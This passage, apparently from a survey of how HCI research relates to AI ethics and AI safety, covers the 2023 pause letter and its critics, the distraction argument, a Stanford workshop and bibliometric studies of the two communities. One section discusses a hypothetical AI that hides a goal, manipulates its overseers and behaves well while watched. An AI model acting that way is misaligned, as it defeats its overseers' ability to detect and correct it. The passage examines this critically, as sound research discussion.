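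Patents are an incomplete measure of academic influence on industry, because software teams can copy a design without patenting anything and researchers carry ideas with them when they join a company. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* came largely from people inside the company, so its ideas did not have to pass from academia to industry. Still, the evidence suggests that a typical academic study has little influence on how quickly companies sell AI, and that much of its influence arrives late. If advanced AI is only a few years away, a ten-year delay makes most of this research irrelevant to the race.

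A finding that never reaches a product cannot speed up adoption, but it cannot prevent overreliance either. Researchers who claim their work will make AI use safer are claiming influence over products, so they cannot deny that influence when someone raises the side effects. The exception is research meant for people outside the product team. A regulator could use a study of missed diagnoses to require testing before a hospital buys a system, and a safety team could use it to design supervision for unreleased models.

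### Choosing what to speed up

Some people concerned with catastrophic risk want certain AI tools to spread faster. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made this case in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect AI to create dangers that people and institutions will not be ready for, and they propose speeding up selected AI applications that could help if they arrive in time. These include tools for judging evidence and forecasting, tools that help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, and tools for particular threats, such as automated alignment research.

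Their proposal changes the question from whether adoption is harmful to which kinds are. It also gives human-AI interaction a larger role than the checklist does. A forecasting tool protects nobody if officials find it confusing, or if they follow it when it is wrong. Designers therefore have to get officials to use the tool and teach them when to doubt it, which is the aim of research on appropriate reliance.

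Choosing which applications to speed up is difficult because most of these tools run on the same general models. A ministry that buys a system for checking evidence pays the company that is training the next model. A tool that helps two governments negotiate may also help a company plan a takeover. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt can answer that companies will build the general models in any case, and that a small push can bring a neglected application forward by months while adding little to a very large market. Conjecture rejected this argument about other people's actions in the case of RLHF, but it is stronger here because an application with few paying customers brings in little revenue.

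Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a race. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications by people and organisations. Adoption takes much longer, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One cause was that the model had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection.

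Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends heavily on deployment. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal, so defences have to sit elsewhere, such as in email filters. The two expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. They also think a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, so customers, regulators and the risk of lawsuits push companies towards control. By their reasoning, research that makes people better supervisors would speed up adoption, and the faster adoption would be a sign that safety had improved.

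The disagreement with the safety community is about where a catastrophe could start. If AI becomes dangerous only as organisations hand it real power, slow and careful adoption gives people many chances to intervene, and HCI researchers study the right place. If a model could do great damage while its developer is still testing it, or through a single reckless customer, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection, and the speed of adoption matters mainly through the money it brings in. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from market incentives covers failures that customers notice, but it is much weaker for the hidden failures in the dangerous valley.

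### Researchers who fear serving sales

People in HCI and neighbouring fields have their own version of the worry, usually unrelated to existential risk, that research on trust helps companies sell systems that don't deserve it. Bran Knowles and colleagues argued in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (FAccT 2023) that official lists of what makes AI trustworthy risk reflecting a privileged point of view. Marginalised people may have good reasons for distrust, and treating their distrust as an obstacle to adoption overlooks those reasons. Critics use "human-washing" for something similar, the use of human-centred language to make a product look better than it is.

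In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl described how designers can mislead people with explanations without intending to. In their example, people saw an AI agent display bare numbers as its reasons and took them as a sign of intelligence, although the numbers did not explain why the agent had acted. A company that ran only a satisfaction survey might consider these explanations a success. Bansal's experiments suggest that such a feature could increase errors as well as sales.

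These critics fear outcomes such as unfair treatment, and the safety community fears outcomes such as loss of control, but both object to research that makes people more willing to use AI without making them better at judging it. If a study asks only whether participants trust a system, like it or intend to use it again, a sales team can apply the results directly. If the researchers also record how often participants reject wrong advice and accept correct advice, they can tell whether the extra trust was justified. To check whether a study does this, a reviewer doesn't have to guess at an author's motives or forecast the AI market.

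## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, and where HCI stood, 2023–2024

In 2023, people worried about unfair treatment by AI clashed publicly with those worried about losing control of it. Commentators often call researchers who study the social effects of existing systems the AI ethics community and contrast them with the AI safety community. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the two sides arguing on social media, at conferences, in preprints and through public bets.

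### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories refused. It warned of machine-made propaganda and lost jobs, and also of nonhuman minds that might one day replace people. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

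The first footnote cites twelve works as evidence of profound risks, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper criticised large language models for their environmental impact, their biased training data and how easily readers mistake their output for the words of someone who means them.

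The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not want it cited for this purpose, and replied on 31 March through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought fear and hype overshadowed these. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted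 gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing outputs to have a say.

Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

The reply was partly unfair, since the Future of Life Institute had asked for liability for harm caused by AI and had written that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But the institute offered nothing to the exploited workers. It explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, so laboratories could have obeyed the letter in full without reducing any of the harms on DAIR's list. In October 2023 the institute joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter calling for three US policies against both current and future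 harms.

In DAIR's reply, Gebru and her co-authors wrote that describing AI as a powerful mind lures people into trusting ChatGPT uncritically, and they cited their own 2021 paper for support. This is a claim about overreliance, which directly concerns HCI. A researcher could test it by describing the same chatbot to two groups in different words and counting how often each group accepts its mistakes.

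### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation directed by Dan Hendrycks, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories besides the famous ones. The centre explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might help. Because the statement proposed no remedy, people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it.

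The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the world must deal with the harms AI was already causing, and Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks. The sentence people signed mentioned none of this. Critics of the pause letter now saw the companies building AI warn that it might kill everyone, and suspected that the warning served those companies' interests.

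### The distraction argument

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses the term "distraction argument" for the claim that concern about unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now. According to this argument, justice for those people is postponed until a speculative danger has been dealt with.

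*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs, step by step, the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm, which had appeared in fragments in newspapers and blogs. According to this argument, such talk distracts by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate, allowing companies to steer that debate towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist.

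Swoboda and colleagues judge most of these claims unsupported. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy without talking about extinction, usually by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, the opposite of what the argument implies. Public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so a critic may want independent evidence.

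In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments in which they showed 10,800 participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but did not make them worry less about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

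This is good evidence about public opinion, but the distraction argument is also about money and jobs. A funder with ten grants to award still has to choose between risks, even if the public can worry about several at once. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are likely. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean the training data, while someone worried about loss of control may expect that to achieve little. Testing the argument properly would mean tracking the budgets of particular companies and foundations over several years.

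### Whose terms

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a different criticism in *Science* in 2023. Their article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, opens by noting that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems, and that the British government had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. The cuts fit the distraction argument, but their timing alone does not show that companies moved money from trust and safety to AI safety.

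Lazar and Nelson argued that a narrowly technical agenda could not deal with the dangers of advanced AI, present or potential, but they did not ask governments to stop caring about it. Lazar summarised their argument in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, writing that researchers should place the risks of a technical system within the wider social systems it belongs to. DAIR had wanted to move the debate away from future AI, whereas Lazar and Nelson kept the word "safety" and tried to change who defines it.

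Others distrusted the word "safety" itself. In November 2023 the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, said that AI safety must cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Brian Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, noted in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that she still tied policy to "safe AI".

The argument closest to HCI is in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, by Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, and Ewa Luger, who holds a chair in human-data interaction. They wrote it shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, after the government announced it was hiring technical experts at "start-up speed". They responded with examples from older safety work. Engineers who designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies for an average man produced cars in which women died at much higher rates.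 They also argued that nobody could design a safe laboratory for dangerous pathogens without knowing what mistakes people make when they are tired.

An escaped pathogen is a catastrophic risk, so the laboratory example shows that human factors belongs even in a strict definition of catastrophic-risk safety. It does not show that the same knowledge is enough for an AI system that works against its operators.

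Andrew Critch, the safety researcher who had ranked fairness and accountability highly in 2020, made a related argument in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024). He wrote that no technical field, explicitly including technical alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply its results, though researchers would like to find one.

### The scoping argument and the Stanford workshop

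Engineers complain that they cannot turn the ethics community's calls for justice or inclusivity into changes to the training data or the model, even if they fully agree with the critique. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

On 16 and 17 November 2023, a workshop at Stanford University, which Lazar helped to organise, brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes the event. Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini later argued for a broad definition of AI safety.

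Dylan Hadfield-Mennell, of MIT, used a theorem from technical AI safety to argue for inclusion. He and Simon Zhuang had studied the case of a person who cares about several things but can tell a machine to maximise only some of them. Under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps optimising will eventually make the person arbitrarily badly off, because it takes resources from whatever the instructions leave out.

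For example, suppose a machine has nine units of effort to divide among three features. The true value is the product of the three amounts, but the machine has information about only the first two.

| Effort on the three features | Score the machine sees | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 27 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 | 0 |

The score rises at every step while the true value falls to nothing. Hadfield-Mennell then replaced the one person with several people, each of whom cares about one feature. By the same mathematics, a recommender system that ignores someone's concerns will end up making that person worse off than before. This turns a demand for inclusion into a condition on what the system optimises. Audience members objected that real features are seldom independent. If improving one also improves another, the excluded person may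 be partly protected.

Other speakers had already tried inclusion in practice. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described how a representative sample of about 1,000 people in the US had proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. His team trained one model on the rules that had enough support and another on rules written by the company. The two performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's rules was slightly less biased on a standard test. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind reported on focus groups with people from four marginalised groups in the United States. The discussions led to rules that differed in important ways from the developers' own.

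These projects are quite a good answer to the scoping argument, since each produced something an engineer can use. But something is lost in the process. Majority voting can drop a minority's concerns, and in the focus-group study, researchers rather than participants condensed the discussions into rules. Several people at the workshop worried that formal models define an idea too early. Their example was intersectionality, the way disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine, which computer scientists often reduce to a much simpler idea.

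Shalaleh Rismani, of the Quebec AI institute Mila, proposed using System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then map who controls what and look for control actions that could lead to those losses. The method treats people and machines as parts of one system, much as the field of human factors does. Rismani accepted that it suits accidents better than deliberate harm, and that it works less well for chatbots, which can receive and produce almost anything.

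Contact between the AI ethics and AI safety communities continued in 2025, when Samuel Curtis, Ravi Iyer and colleagues posted a *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. They acknowledged past conflict but found significant overlap in what the two groups wanted from AI. Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger, both from the safety community, helped write it.

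### Two ways of working

The dispute was also about how each community decides what it knows. Shazeda Ahmed opened the Stanford workshop with a study of the safety community, which she and four co-authors published in April 2024 as "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" in the journal *First Monday*. They examined four activities that hold together the community's epistemic culture, meaning its shared way of producing and judging knowledge.

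Online forums and career advice matter most, because they recruit people and record what the AI safety community has learned. Moderators of the Alignment Forum decide who is expert enough to contribute, so it partly replaces a journal. Forecasts of AI progress give people a reason to join, especially when AI advances faster than expected. The research comes largely from AI companies and from non-profits with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Prize competitions draw in outsiders, though Ahmed thought they mattered less.

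Ahmed's analysis explains how the AI safety community grew so fast and why its members share assumptions, but it cannot show whether those assumptions are wrong. She also suggested that the ethics community could learn from how well the safety community organises. When *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) appeared, AI safety had no independent conference and depended on workshops at machine learning meetings, so a forum was a practical solution as well as a cultural preference.

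The table gives the usual pattern, with HCI as a third column. Each community has many exceptions.

| | AI ethics | Catastrophic-risk safety | HCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical evidence | Documented harm, audits of deployed systems | Forecasts, theoretical arguments, attempts to make models misbehave | Experiments with people, interviews, field studies |
| Where work appears | FAccT and other archival conferences, journals | Preprints, forums, machine learning conferences | CHI, CSCW and other archival conferences |
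| Common sources of money | Public research councils, universities, foundations | AI companies, donors linked to effective altruism | Public research councils, universities, technology companies |
| Qualitative study | Central | Uncommon | Common |
| Affected people | Should help to decide what gets built | Usually humanity as a whole | Users and participants, sometimes co-designers |

The two sides disagree most sharply about evidence. The ethics community distrusts claims about systems that nobody can examine, because a company can use such claims to look responsible while it ignores complaints about its products. Safety researchers reply that no one would be left to document an extinction, so people have to reason in advance from weaker evidence. Both points are sound. Accepting only documented harm rules out learning about a catastrophe before it happens, but a community that relies on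 its own members' forecasts has few ways to find out that it is wrong.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the same issue of *First Monday*. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, among them transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and inspired much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task. Separately, they argued that "safe AGI" is not a meaningful promise because nobody can properly test a system without a defined purpose. They urged researchers to build systems for specific tasks, which engineers can test.

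People in the movements they criticised disputed the grouping. James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already objected to the acronym in 2023, when Torres and others were using it online. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and argued that it groups together people who disagree with one another and leaves out the left-wing futurists among them. A safety researcher can add that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true, and that someone can fear losing control of AI without holding any view about the far future. The point about testing is harder to dismiss, because laboratories can check a particular model for a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, but even a long list of such checks does not cover everything a general system might do.

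### Where HCI researchers were

HCI researchers did not write the documents that began this dispute. None of the twelve works in the pause letter's first footnote is a CHI or CSCW paper. The Center for AI Safety listed philosophers, lawyers, economists, physicists and climate scientists among its signatories but did not mention HCI. Individual HCI researchers may still have signed. The Stanford organisers paired safety with fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

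Some people with a background in HCI took part, such as Luger. Mark Riedl, who had studied misleading explanations with Ehsan, proposed in a talk at Stanford that AI be trained to follow the norms of the community it works in, using stories as examples of those norms. When the audience asked who would determine the norms, he said the group using the system should, which left open who within the group decides.

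Other people often placed HCI on the ethics side because FAccT publishes both HCI and ethics research, but this classification was inconsistent. When Roytburg and Miller later mapped the ethics and safety communities, they included FAccT but neither CHI nor CSCW, so a study of overreliance could be counted as ethics or left out depending on where it was published.

The experiments did not depend on either side's beliefs. Buçinca and her co-authors could measure how often people accepted an AI's wrong ingredient suggestion without any opinion on superintelligence, and a reader who cared only about racial bias or only about extinction could use their result. But a field that stays out of an argument has little influence on the categories that result. By the end of 2023, many people were sorting AI research into present harms and future catastrophes, and they put studies of people using current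 chatbots under present harms.

### Alignment as human-centred computing

In *HCC Is All You Need* (2024), Eric Gilbert of the University of Michigan argued in barely a page that alignment is a kind of human-centred computing (HCC), an academic field that contains HCI. He reasoned that if alignment means bringing a complex technology into line with what people want, HCC researchers have worked on it for more than forty years. They have asked who the people are, how to find out what they want, whether those wants are stable and whether people can help with the design.

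"To observe norms", Gilbert also put the argument as an equation, a joke about machine learning papers. In simpler notation it is

{(AI, L) : AI has the lowest total of L(AI, h) over every human want h} ⊂ HCC

L is a loss function, which measures how badly an AI system satisfies a given want. The left side is the set of all systems that minimise such a loss, across all the things people want. The symbol ⊂ means that this set is contained in HCC.

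Gilbert excluded one kind of alignment from the start, the kind he associated with people who pursue AGI and with "grifters", citing Ahmed's study and the paper by Gebru and Torres. In doing so, he sided in passing with the ethics community and set aside the safety community's main concern. His claim covers only the rest, which he considered sensible, and even there the shared goal supports it less than he suggests. Engineers who design aircraft brakes also try to make a complex technology do what people want, but HCI researchers don't claim brakes as their subject.

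Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described the irritation behind papers like Gilbert's in a post on a statistics blog. She remembered HCI researchers bristling when Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, called for a new human-centred engineering discipline, as though theirs did not exist. Researchers with resources founded centres for human-centred AI or took senior jobs in technology companies. Many others watched as people reinvented their work.

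Hullman thought HCI could help with alignment by making a serious attempt to find out what different groups need before anyone builds the system. In her view, taking that seriously would mean rethinking almost everything about models meant for the public. Machine learning researchers expected a different kind of help. She compared the situation to a client asking a statistician for a better technique for data already collected, when the statistician's most useful advice is that the client needs different data. In RLHF, for example, developers might ask an HCI researcher how to design the screen on which people compare two answers. Hullman suspected that psychophysics, the study of how people judge stimuli, would help more with that, and that machine learning researchers could probably manage it alone.

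She also told her own field to make more effort, because people who want to change another discipline have to understand its concerns first. She said HCI researchers might have to become machine learning researchers for a while and publish at machine learning conferences.

### What a safety researcher could answer

A reader of Hullman's post replied that a typical alignment researcher would regard the user interface as one of many places where an advanced system could fail. If a powerful AI contained a component whose goal conflicted with human goals, and the system was clever enough to manipulate people to achieve that goal, better interface design would not obviously help, because the fault would be in the AI itself.

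Hullman replied that many of her colleagues would be offended to hear HCI reduced to the last layer of a product. She described designers who set out to show global health experts the uncertainty in disease outbreak data. The designers found that the largest uncertainty was in the quality of the data from each place, and that only the experts knew this. They had to rethink the problem before any interface could be useful. But Hullman agreed that HCI would not solve many of the specific problems that machine learning researchers call alignment.

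The reader's example does contain a human step, however. A system can manipulate people only if someone is taken in, and researchers can test by experiment whether an overseer notices, as in the debate studies. But HCI methods cannot find the hidden goal. If a system behaves well in front of everyone who examines it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, asking users what they want and watching them work will reveal nothing wrong. A safety researcher can therefore accept that the study of overseers belongs to HCI but reject Gilbert's claim that all of alignment does.

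Another reader wrote that training materials in large companies tell employees to check an AI's predictions, but the employees soon ignore the advice. The reader asked how to design a system that makes people check, which is a problem within HCI's own field. Hullman doubted that model providers could do this where users have no incentive to verify anything.

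## Measuring the distance between the communities, 2025–2026

Hullman and her readers argued from their own experience. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers tried to measure how far apart the communities are. They looked at who writes papers together, checked whether papers discuss the other side's ideas, and asked researchers how much they value studies of people. Most of this work concerns the gap between AI ethics and AI safety, so it is weaker evidence about HCI than it may seem.

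### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Nine cover machine learning, AI in general or language technology. The other three are the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

They searched titles and abstracts for 114 phrases typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. In a trial, the search found most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model to classify each remaining paper, based on its title and abstract, by whether safety or ethics was the main topic. Two people checked 120 of these classifications, and each agreed with more than 90% of them. The filtering left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

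The phrases also determined each paper's label. A paper that matched only safety phrases counted as pure safety (2,874 papers), one that matched only ethics phrases as pure ethics (2,959), and one that matched both as mixed (609). The label for research on how people supervise AI therefore depends heavily on wording. "Human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control" are on the ethics list, while "scalable oversight" and "human feedback" are on the safety list. "Overreliance" is on neither. An experiment in which programmers review an AI agent's code could count as ethics or safety, depending on which phrase the paper uses. The experiment with doctors might be excluded entirely, because the model was instructed to reject papers that merely apply AI to another field.

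Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller link researchers who have written a paper together, and measure homophily as the share of links that connect members of the same group. If two groups were equal in size and their members picked co-authors at random, that share would be about half. Roytburg and Miller found 83.1%, significantly more than when they assigned the group labels at random.

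They calculated this for the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection. Of these, 1,233 had a pure safety record and 1,003 a pure ethics record. The other 2,328, or 51%, had a mixed record.

More than half of the authors Roytburg and Miller studied had published in the vocabulary of both communities, which is hard to reconcile with their word "schism". Only 9.5% of the papers mix the two vocabularies, so many of these authors have probably written some papers as safety research and others as ethics research.

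Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are internal. For every 100 links between the two groups, there are therefore about 277 among safety researchers and 214 among ethics researchers, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are internal. The three percentages fit a network that has only two groups, which gives a clue to how the calculation treats mixed authors.

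Roytburg and Miller either left out the mixed authors or sorted each one into safety or ethics. Leaving them out would contradict their definitions. A joint paper counts towards both authors' records, so an author with only safety papers cannot share one with an author who has only ethics papers, and there would be no links between the groups. They probably sorted mixed authors by which way they lean. Someone with four safety papers and one on fairness would then count as a safety researcher, and the 83.1% would mean that co-authors usually lean the same way. This is much weaker than how they summarise the result, which is that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one side.

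The 51% figure has a weakness in the other direction. A paper counts as mixed if it contains a single phrase from the other list, and "AI transparency" is on the safety list while "transparency" is on the ethics list. Some authors may therefore count as mixed because of one word in one abstract.

The homophily measure is also partly circular, because co-authors share the papers that determine their labels. If two people have each published two papers, including one together, they share half their record. Assigning labels at random removes this link, so the real network would look more divided than the random one in any field sorted by topic. Applying the same method to another pair of subjects, such as image and language research, would show how much of the 83.1% is ordinary specialisation.

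### How few people connect the groups

Roytburg and Miller also looked at chains of co-authors. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher who share a co-author are linked by a chain of two steps. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors are on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two groups. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging links to 5% of papers, but the results table counts authors.

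A few people with very many co-authors connect most of this network, whatever the subject. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 5% of authors were still on 86.4% of the chains. The actual division between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points to that share, so the result is weak evidence that these two communities in particular depend on a handful of go-betweens.

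Their figures for how easily authors can reach one another are more informative.

| Pairs of authors | Connected within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

The two groups are somewhat separated, since 16.9% of mixed pairs are within five steps, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But within five or seven steps, ethics researchers can reach safety researchers more easily than they can reach one another. Safety researchers form a tighter network than ethics researchers do. By seven steps, the difference between mixed and same-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

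Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly to avoid counting papers twice, although much safety research appears only as preprints or forum posts. They also acknowledge that people can read and use each other's work without writing together. In 2022, for example, Bowman and colleagues drew on the CHI experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* to study how AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and other organisations, including preprints. They classified each paper only by its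 conference or source, so every overreliance study at FAccT counts as an ethics paper.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, or the tension between the two fields. The integration score measures how far it brings both fields' concerns into a single framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose four levels because a model might default to the middle of a five-point scale when uncertain. They counted 3 and 4 as high, so each paper falls into one of four combinations of high or low engagement and integration.

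| Name | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The total of 3,536 papers excludes 19 that had no full text online. Of these 3,536, 95.4% did not engage with the other field. In the remaining 163, ethics researchers were more than four times as likely as safety researchers to reject the other field's view outright, for example by arguing that fears about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety researchers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing the ethics community's arguments.

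Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 that it had first placed outside disengagement and 100 random papers from within it. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If two raters agree on 80% of papers and chance alone would produce 60%, kappa is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. The first comparison gave 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is fair to moderate agreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own score if they found the reason convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62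 for integration.

The later values aren't an independent test, because the human raters' judgments had moved towards the model's. The raters also checked all the papers in the rare categories but only 100 of more than 3,300 in the large one, so they could easily have missed papers that belonged elsewhere. The three smaller counts are therefore rough. The 95.4% figure is more reliable, since even 163 missed papers would lower it only to about 91%.

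The figure's meaning is less certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberately refusing to address the tension between the fields, but a low score shows only that a paper doesn't discuss it. Someone writing about a language model's internal circuits may have no reason to mention the politics of fairness. Most specialised papers in any science would look disengaged from a neighbouring field by this standard, and the study doesn't include other sciences for comparison.

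The model is also instructed not to count shared subject matter as engagement. A FAccT paper that describes a better way for people to supervise a chatbot during training but never mentions the safety community would get the lowest engagement score, even if alignment researchers could use the result. This is because the score measures only whether the fields argue with each other.

The two fields have more contact by a looser measure. About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers refer to the other field or its literature at least once, though usually in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the wording of titles and abstracts by year and found that the two collections have become more similar, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. They caution that researchers' use of generative AI may make all scientific prose more alike.

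Work that connects the fields usually concerns values. About 31% of the critical bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and 25% with learning what people want from their feedback, compared with roughly 10% each among disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers deals with robustness against attacks, the subject of about a fifth of the disengaged papers. Doubt about what tests of AI can establish is also common to the 163 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an objection that tests examining only a model's output miss its effect on "human perception and behavior". They regard a joint account of what evaluations can prove as the largest opportunity for cooperation. HCI researchers could contribute directly, since their experiments are designed to measure effects on people.

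### How the two literatures describe human-AI interaction

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both work on improving human-AI interaction, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers often treat it as a kind of multi-agent system. In such a system, several decision-makers, here including a person, act in a shared environment, each with its own goals. The ethics papers pay more attention to harm that arises when people use a system, while the safety papers tend to study AI agents that act on their own or interact with other AI agents.

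The multi-agent approach suits problems such as a self-driving car merging into traffic, where designers need to predict how human drivers will respond. It is less well suited to studying Bainbridge's operators. A mathematical agent has goals, information and possible actions, but it doesn't lose a manual skill over the years or stop watching a dull display unless the researcher builds that in. Safety researchers can do so, and some papers in the collection study agents with limited reasoning. But starting from goals and actions makes these failures easy to leave out, much as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left out the bored supervisor.

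Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification also separates the supervision of AI from the study of the people who supervise it. Scalable oversight is in a category of safety methods for controlling AI systems, while automation bias, the human factors term for people's tendency to follow an automatic system even when it is wrong, is in a category of ethics methods called "Human-Computer Interaction and Factors". This makes human factors part of AI ethics, although the field has its roots in accident prevention. The list of ethics risks, which follows an earlier report on language models, also has a group of "Human-Computer Interaction Harms" that includes misplaced trust and emotional dependence.

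Roytburg and Miller had made nearly the same division with their phrase lists. Both studies therefore assume from the start that research on people's reliance on AI is mostly ethics and that research on overseeing AI is safety. They can measure the distance between the resulting groups, but they can't test whether that research was put in the right group.

Interaction harms are a small part of the research even on the ethics side. One of the two researchers assigned each paper up to three risk categories based on its title and abstract. Bias in automated decisions came up 843 times, too much or too little trust in AI 105 times, emotional dependence 17 times, and loss of skill 9 times. These counts depend on one person's judgement, but the differences are large.

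### The missing conferences

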